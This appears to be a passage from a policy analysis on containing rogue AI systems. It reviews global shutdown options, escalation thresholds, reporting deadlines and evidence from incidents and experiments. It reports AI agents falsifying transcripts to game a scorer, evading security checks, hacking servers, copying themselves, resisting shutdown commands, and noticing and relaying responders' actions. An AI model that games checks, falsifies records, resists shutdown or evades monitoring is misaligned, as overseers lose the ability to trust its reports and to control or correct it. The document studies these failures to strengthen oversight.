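*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines three drastic measures. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the paper and builds on it, so the two works aren't fully independent.

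Vermeer first considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded, so the attack could wreck the power grid without destroying the computers it targeted. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

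He then considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. But the United States would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers and nine are based in the United States, so this is more feasible. However, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. People might suffer more than the AI would.
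- **Cutting physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the system, and responders would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

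Finally, Vermeer considers releasing other AI programs against the rogue system. One type would spread quickly and use up the computing power the system needs. Another, which he calls "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the system and delete them. Both would have to break into other people's machines, so a government that released them would itself be running AI without authorization. Vermeer worries that a hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to win. But it could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. Gruetzemacher would mostly save these programs for after containment, because they don't immediately cut off the infrastructure a rogue system needs.

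Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed with others in advance. His paper is a desk analysis, and he notes that nobody could learn the real effects of a pulse attack without carrying one out. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when the targets are known. His conclusion therefore applies mainly to global measures and doesn't rule out the more targeted ones in Class 1.

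### Who would decide, and on what evidence

Officials might not know at first that an AI system was responsible for an incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first round, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

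The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was behind it, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they thought it would be very hard to do both at once. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

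They also found that the government had no detailed plan, no clear list of infrastructure to disconnect first, and little ability to shut down particular systems without shutting down many others. It didn't know what side effects its emergency measures would have. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the agents might have compromised the communications needed to organise a response.

About a third of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercises are decent evidence of what officials and analysts would ask for, but they didn't test whether any measure would work. The organisers also told everyone in the second round that AI agents were responsible, which might be the hardest fact to establish in a real crisis.

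Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and developers to write and rehearse escalation rules. The evidence would come largely from developers' own tests and monitoring, which few outsiders check, so a government might have to justify a network shutdown with evidence from the company whose model caused the problem. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to be able to stop an adversarial system before it passes Class 0.

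*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) separates minor events from emergencies to prevent false alarms. It rates events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, though this may take great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

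They based these categories on 12 scenarios from earlier literature, using economic damage as a rough measure, and they say the boundaries are inexact. Most of their advice applies before an incident. They recommend that organisations decide where they will use AI, which tools it needs, and what it may do with them. Because even a well-aligned system could malfunction, they also recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

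The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Its scale starts at Level 0, with no signs anywhere. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated ones. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

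The 2026 incidents don't fit this scale well. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents broke into a real company's systems and arguably showed several of the warning signs, which suggests Level 4. The scale is also more useful for describing the general state of AI than for deciding how an official should respond to one incident.

| Source | Who decides | On what evidence | What was tested |
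|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | Preset rules for accidents; increasingly senior officials for adversaries | The severity of the incident, with strong verification before Class 2 | Nothing |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers escalate; governments respond | Developers' tests and monitoring, judged by criteria that don't yet exist | Nothing so far; they urge developers to hold drills |
| Vermeer | The US government, acting alone | He assumes officials already know that the threat is imminent and catastrophic | Nothing |
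| Smith and colleagues | The president, on a committee's advice | Fictional intelligence briefings | Participants' discussions and choices, in four exercises |
| Stix and colleagues | Policymakers and organisations that use AI, mostly in advance | Likely severity and persistence | Nothing; they reviewed literature |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Others, using the warning level | Seven warning signs | Policymakers' awareness, in two exercises held before the levels appeared |

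China has gone further in one respect by issuing official guidance. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, and China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A guide for AI services may be of limited help, though, when no company is operating the model.

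Responding to copies in several countries would require governments to cooperate, or one government to act on another's territory. Gruetzemacher names this as one of the main gaps in his framework. In all four RAND exercises, participants wanted a channel to China that officials had set up before the crisis. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international bodies should keep ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis, because improvising a response would take too long and a comprehensive treaty may never arrive.

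### When a shutdown is worth the harm

A network shutdown would interrupt emergency services, traffic control and payments. A power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment, and an outage lasting days could stop deliveries of food and medicine. Reconnecting also takes time. When Google briefly suspended Railway, the resulting outage was long.

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments begin a class of containment measures when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage those measures would cause. This would stop them from disconnecting a region over a minor incident. But if officials count only the damage already done, they will act too late against a system that is spreading quickly. They should compare the harm containment would cause with the future harm it would prevent.

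On average, a shutdown does more good than harm if *r* × *e* × *D* is greater than *S*, where *r* is the chance that the alarm is correct, *D* is the further harm the system would do if nobody stopped it, *e* is the share of *D* that the shutdown would prevent, and *S* is the harm from the shutdown itself. If officials are 20% sure of the alarm and expect the shutdown to prevent half the harm, *D* must be more than ten times *S*. Vermeer's analysis suggests that *e* would be low for global measures, which makes them even harder to justify.

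False alarms would be common if many automatic breakers were in use. If 1,000 data centres each had a breaker that tripped by mistake once in ten years, there would be about 100 false alarms a year, or roughly two a week. That might be tolerable if each affected one building for an hour, but not if each disconnected a country. Gruetzemacher mostly rules out automatic breakers for Class 2 for this reason.

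The calculation can also make drastic measures too easy to justify. If someone sets *D* at human extinction, even a tiny chance that the alarm is correct could seem to justify any shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That is a good argument for preparing, but it would be a poor basis for cutting off a country's electricity. Governments should also require a minimum level of confidence in the alarm and good reason to think the measure would work.

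Gruetzemacher's main proposal for limiting the harm from shutdowns is to invest in resilience beforehand. Reserves of food and medicine, along with backup power, would reduce *S*, so leaders could order a necessary shutdown with less fear of the consequences. He also wants physical safeguards to keep recovery possible. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and power plants could have manual shutdowns that no software can override. He adds that credible preparations might deter a system from attempting a takeover, but this assumes that the system would weigh its chances of success.

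Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Many of these investments would be useful in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they aren't wasted if no AI system ever escapes. But Gruetzemacher is probably too optimistic when he calls resilience politically easy, since he himself notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Some safeguards would also create new dangers, since anyone who stole the authorisation codes for robots could disable all the robots.

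### Which class the test case falls into

On Monday morning, the 100 unapproved instances are a Class 0 incident, because the company or its cloud provider can isolate them all without disrupting anyone else. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation. Finding on Wednesday that an agent had disguised the instances would make the incident more worrying but wouldn't change its class.

The incident would move to Class 1 if investigators found copies running with several providers or in several countries, and new copies kept appearing after each removal. A single copy on a known outside server would not be enough if the server's owner or provider agreed to disconnect it. Running a one-terabyte model normally takes at least 13 AI processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so authorities could start with companies that rent out such processors before restricting whole networks.

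Class 2 would require much more. The copies would have to threaten many lives, for example by controlling power or water systems. Officials would need good reason to think that narrower measures had failed or would come too late, and they would have to expect the shutdown to prevent more harm than it caused.

The company should warn the government's cybersecurity agency as soon as it has evidence that an agent reached the weights, because containment is easy only for a short time, which could pass while the company waits for proof that a copy escaped. But restricting anyone's network isn't justified while it's uncertain whether a copy escaped.

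## Whether the duties work when the system evades them

Reporting deadlines, shutdown procedures and emergency plans all depend on people being able to find out what a system did and where it is running. In the 2026 incidents, people usually could find out eventually, because the developers held transcripts and the agents rarely tried to hide from the developers' staff. A system that concealed itself, altered its records or copied itself to unknown machines would undermine each duty in a different way. The Hugging Face intrusion and a few experiments give some idea of how close current systems come to doing this.

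### Deadlines that start with discovery

A deadline that runs from discovery, or from a reasonable belief that something happened, never starts if the system stays hidden, and officials may take the lack of reports to mean that nothing has happened. Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the only reporting trigger that doesn't require harm is a model's deception of its developer. The company therefore needs evidence of the deception before it has anything to report, and it will have less evidence the better the deception works.

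Skilled intruders can go unnoticed even in an organisation that has asked for a test. In August 2026, CISA published lessons from two exercises in which its staff attacked critical-infrastructure organisations at their request. At one, the attackers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The other organisation's team caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA's staff then continued as if they had got in, and the team still intercepted part of their activity. The attackers were people, and two organisations are too few to give a detection rate, but the time a hidden AI system goes unnoticed would probably vary just as much between networks.

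Other AI agents can't be relied on to report what they see. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, searched about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating and hacking around them. They found between three and six, none of which went ahead. Some considered reporting outside their task, some saw no easy way to reach a person, and some posted a warning on the agents' own message board instead. Developers could make it easier to reach a person by giving agents an address for such warnings. The address should be internal because models can also send false reports, as happened with the Philadelphia police.

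### Records that the system can alter

An incident report is only as reliable as the records it is based on, and in the Hugging Face case agents falsified some of their records. OpenAI gave the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, the transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. It had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the investigators checked selected passages by hand.

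In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. Every example the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. They had found a forbidden way to produce the correct answers, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, though OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. The agents also reasoned often about evading automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but less so about the records, since a false entry meant for a scorer can also mislead a human reader.

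The 7% figure covers only agents that used the message board, where the methods for falsifying records circulated, so it doesn't apply to AI agents in general or to all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched that week. The true share within that group could be higher, because subtle falsification would be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or larger-scale cases and found none, but they don't rule them out.

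Two things limited the damage. Agents had to prepare the deception in steps that their transcripts recorded, and they showed little interest in falsifying their recorded reasoning, which often described what they were doing. Many did try to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the log files they could reach were separate from the system that produced the transcripts. The investigators found no case in which an agent had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period they studied.

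Missing records were a larger problem. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final collection contained a little over 90%, which the investigators estimated by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to the agent that wrote it. Most transcripts still had small gaps, and none recorded the time of each action.

Agents began falsifying records on 9 July, but the investigators did not learn about the false entries until their third visit, on 15 and 16 August. If OpenAI had owed California a report within 15 days of recognising its role, the report would have been due on 4 August. Unless OpenAI's own staff had already found the false entries, that report would have relied on transcripts that nobody knew were partly false.

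Using GPT-5.6 Sol weakens the analysis, because the model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Cotra said the investigators don't think the model deceived them but can't confirm it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The finding that agents falsified records is solid because the clearest examples are plain to a human reader, but it is less certain that they did so only on a small scale.

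### Copies that nobody has counted

Shutting a system down completely requires a full list of its copies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models could make new copies by themselves. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

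| Model doing the copying | Successes when the model didn't refuse | All attempts, including refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 59 |

The Qwen models copied their own open weights, which anyone can download. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. This showed that they have the skills needed to copy a model, but not that they can steal a closely guarded one.

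In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy launched the next break-in, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The trial showed that this is possible, but the result was not typical. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, only 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third, even with refusals excluded, so a copy that had only one try would usually fail to produce another.

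These conditions were much easier than real ones. The researchers gave the models the address of each target. Every server had a single planted flaw, no security software, login details stored where an intruder would find them, and processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding suitable servers that are also poorly protected, which they didn't test.

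The experiment also measured ability rather than inclination, because the models were following instructions. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found that success on its own replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but recorded no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Current models therefore seem increasingly able to copy themselves but show little sign of doing so unprompted, though a person could still instruct them to.

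### Illustration 1: copies that double every three days

Suppose one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every three days. After *t* days there are 2^(*t*/3) copies on average. The table shows how many would exist at each reporting deadline if the company discovered the escape immediately.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Imminent danger of death or serious injury, in the three US states | 1.26 |
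| 72 hours | Ordinary reports in New York and Illinois | 2 |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU Code | 3.2 |
| 15 days | Ordinary reports in California | 32 |

Any delay before discovery multiplies these numbers. If the system ran undetected for nine days, as in the test case, there would already be eight copies at discovery, 16 by the 72-hour deadline and 256 by the 15-day deadline.

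The three-day figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that every copy survives, that each keeps multiplying at the same rate, and that suitable machines never run out. The last assumption is the least realistic. In the Palisade tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million within a day, and there are surely far fewer poorly protected servers that could run such a model. Growth would therefore be limited by the supply of machines long before it was limited by copying speed.

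Removing copies also changes the result. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows by about 26% a day, so responders who removed more than about 21% of the copies each day would reduce the total. They could begin before anyone filed a report. The table therefore shows how many copies there could be if responders waited for outside help before removing any. A shorter reporting deadline would not reduce that number if the recipient did not act on the report.

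### Illustration 2: finding all of 100 copies

Suppose that 100 copies exist and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, the search misses one. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100, responders would need about a 99.95% chance of finding each copy.

The 37% figure assumes that each copy is found independently, which is doubtful. Copies that share an account, a payment card or a key tend to be found together. In the test case, the cloud provider's list of machines would reveal all 100 instances at once, so the figure doesn't apply to them. It better fits copies scattered across unrelated hosts. Shared hiding places could also make a search less effective, because one blind spot might conceal ten copies.

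A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the chance of finding every copy to about 99%. Repeating the same search would add much less, which is a strong reason to combine different kinds of evidence, such as billing records, network traffic and searches for the weights.

A missed copy may also be harmless, for example because it has no network connection, no usable credentials or too little computing power to do much. But if it can multiply as in the first illustration, there could be 32 copies again after 15 days.

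### Shutdown commands that the system resists

Responders who know where a system is running must still be able to stop it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the evidence that AI models resist shutdown and finds it too weak to support claims about existential risk. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would start a program to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

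OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

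Thorstad objects that the study used a single task in which continuing to run caused no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He also thinks the DeepMind result points to unclear instructions as much as to a wish to avoid shutdown. These are good reasons to doubt that the models had a stable drive to keep running, but they are less reassuring to a responder, because an agent in an unauthorized account may never have received clear instructions about shutdown.

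The experiments test whether a model accepts a stop command that it can block. A cloud provider that switches off a machine doesn't need the model's cooperation. Shutdown resistance is therefore mainly a reason to put the controls where the agent can't reach them. Resistance makes little difference when responders know about a copy and control the machine it runs on, and a copy they don't know about won't receive a command.

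In the Hugging Face case, agents kept their projects going without protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results might help other agents. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Stopping any one of these agents would have left others to continue the work.

A large simultaneous stop had more effect. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped together, and activity fell sharply. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until the next day. This was an accidental test at best, but it supports stopping every known instance at the same time.

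### Messages that the system can read

A coordinated shutdown depends on the system not knowing about it in advance. An agent with access to the company's email or chat could learn when the shutdown will happen and which machines responders have found. It might then move to other machines or delete evidence. Wijk and colleagues weren't asked to establish how far the agents had compromised either company, so their investigation can't settle whether the agents could have read staff messages.

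An agent can also discover a response through its effects. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one posted a message telling the others. Another attributed the failure to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait. Earlier, agents had built automatic alerts to tell one another when their environments restarted. Keeping messages secret would therefore help responders only until their first visible action, which is another reason to prepare all the steps in advance and carry them out together.

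### What the remedies would cost

Lawmakers could start reporting deadlines from reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the reasonable belief that New York and Illinois use. In the test case, a 72-hour deadline would then run from Monday at 09:00 instead of Wednesday at 15:00, so the report would be due on Thursday rather than Saturday. But three of the four possible explanations involve no deception by the model, and two of those three are ordinary mistakes, so officials would receive many false alarms.

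Automated monitoring would make this worse. Anthropic's July review found six serious runs among 141,006. If a monitor caught all six but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms, and 96% of its alerts would be mistaken. A workable rule would give staff a short time, perhaps a day, to find an innocent explanation, and require a report if they couldn't. It should also treat gaps in the record as suspicious, but only if they are unexplained, because ordinary restarts seem to have caused many of the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts.

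Short first notices with later updates, which the EU Code already uses, suit cases where the records may be false. The investigators in the Hugging Face case substantially rewrote their report after each return visit. A first notice should therefore identify which facts come only from records that the system could have changed. One drawback is that officials may act on early mistakes, and another is that both companies and officials have to keep track of several versions. A company might also send a vague notice to meet the deadline and then delay the details, so the updates need deadlines too.

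Keeping logs with an outside organisation would stop an agent from deleting them later. But in the Hugging Face case, the false information entered the record as the agents worked, so an outside archive would have preserved it. Investigators would still need separate records that the agent had no part in writing. In the test case, they could check the instances' own account of those nine days against the provider's activity log.

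Maintaining two sets of records is expensive and technically difficult, and any outside archive would contain private data and attract thieves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops held for NIST and a review of 87 papers, lists logging across distributed infrastructure and identifying deceptive behaviour among the notable unsolved problems. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and may then update its log-management guidance. For now, companies could limit the expense by keeping independent records only for their most capable agents.

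Separate communication channels are cheaper. A company can give its responders phones and accounts that don't depend on its normal login system, along with a printed list of contacts at its cloud providers. The main drawback is confusion, since people left off these channels may miss important news, and decisions made by phone leave a poor record unless someone takes notes. Responders also need a way to check who is calling, because an AI system could imitate a colleague's voice. False alarms may bring in senior staff at night, and if that happens often, they could start to ignore the channel.

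Drills can reveal whether the other measures work. Many drills tell participants where the problem is, which leaves out the hardest part of finding an evasive system. A better drill would have an outside team hide a harmless program on a few company machines and measure how long staff take to find every copy. Drills interrupt normal work, and a mistaken shutdown during one could harm customers. Staff should keep the plans and results away from the agents and their training data, or a future model could learn where the company looks.

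Hosts and victims could have duties too, because they may hold the only evidence the system didn't write. A host could see the large transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning that Air and colleagues describe as signs of replication, but legitimate AI work often looks the same. If every cloud provider had to report these signs, recipients would get more false alarms than they could handle, and customers would lose considerable privacy. A narrower duty to preserve records and investigate after a credible warning would cause far fewer false alarms and intrude much less on privacy, but it wouldn't help if nobody gave a warning.

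Victims should have an even lighter duty. They could be required to keep the relevant logs and notify the apparent source of an intrusion, without having to prove that an AI system was responsible. Even this could be a burden for a small charity or a volunteer software project. Some victims might also hesitate to admit weak security, so giving prompt notice shouldn't expose them to a penalty. After giving notice, they could compare their logs with the transcripts that operators should share under the October practices.

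### Can the duties still work?

The best argument that the duties can work against an evasive system is that a large model has to run on powerful processors that somebody owns and pays for. Its work produces bills, network traffic and records on other people's machines. The system has to avoid or falsify all of these to stay hidden, while responders may need only one good lead. In the Hugging Face case, the falsified entries were small, and the agents left signs of their preparations. Even finding 99 of 100 copies would make the emergency much smaller. The duties can also help when a report arrives late, because a company that must report incidents has a reason to keep good logs and practise its response.

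Those who expect the duties to fail can point out that most of this evidence comes from agents that weren't trying to hide from people. A capable evader would avoid the mistakes that gave the July agents away, and it might choose a smaller model that needs only one processor. Agents are also improving quickly, with success in the Palisade test rising from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. Cotra told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for gaps if they have the same motives. She wants minimum standards that make models less inclined to cheat, with rules that apply to every developer. On this view, duties that begin after discovery come too late to be the main defence.

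The two sides could agree on every experiment described here, but they disagree about whether future evaders will still need enough computing power to be noticed and leave records outside their control. They also judge success differently, since one side wants to reduce the harm and the other fears that a single surviving copy could undo the work.

The optimistic case is currently stronger than the pessimistic one for large models on rented machines, provided that somebody compares the independent records. It is weaker for an agent inside its developer's own network, where the agent may be able to reach both the logs and the shutdown controls. It is weakest for small models on ordinary consumer hardware, which may have no host monitoring them and no bill large enough to notice. The pessimistic case would be much stronger if a model copied itself, unprompted, to well-defended servers, or deceived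 investigators who had independent logs. Neither appears to have happened in a published test.
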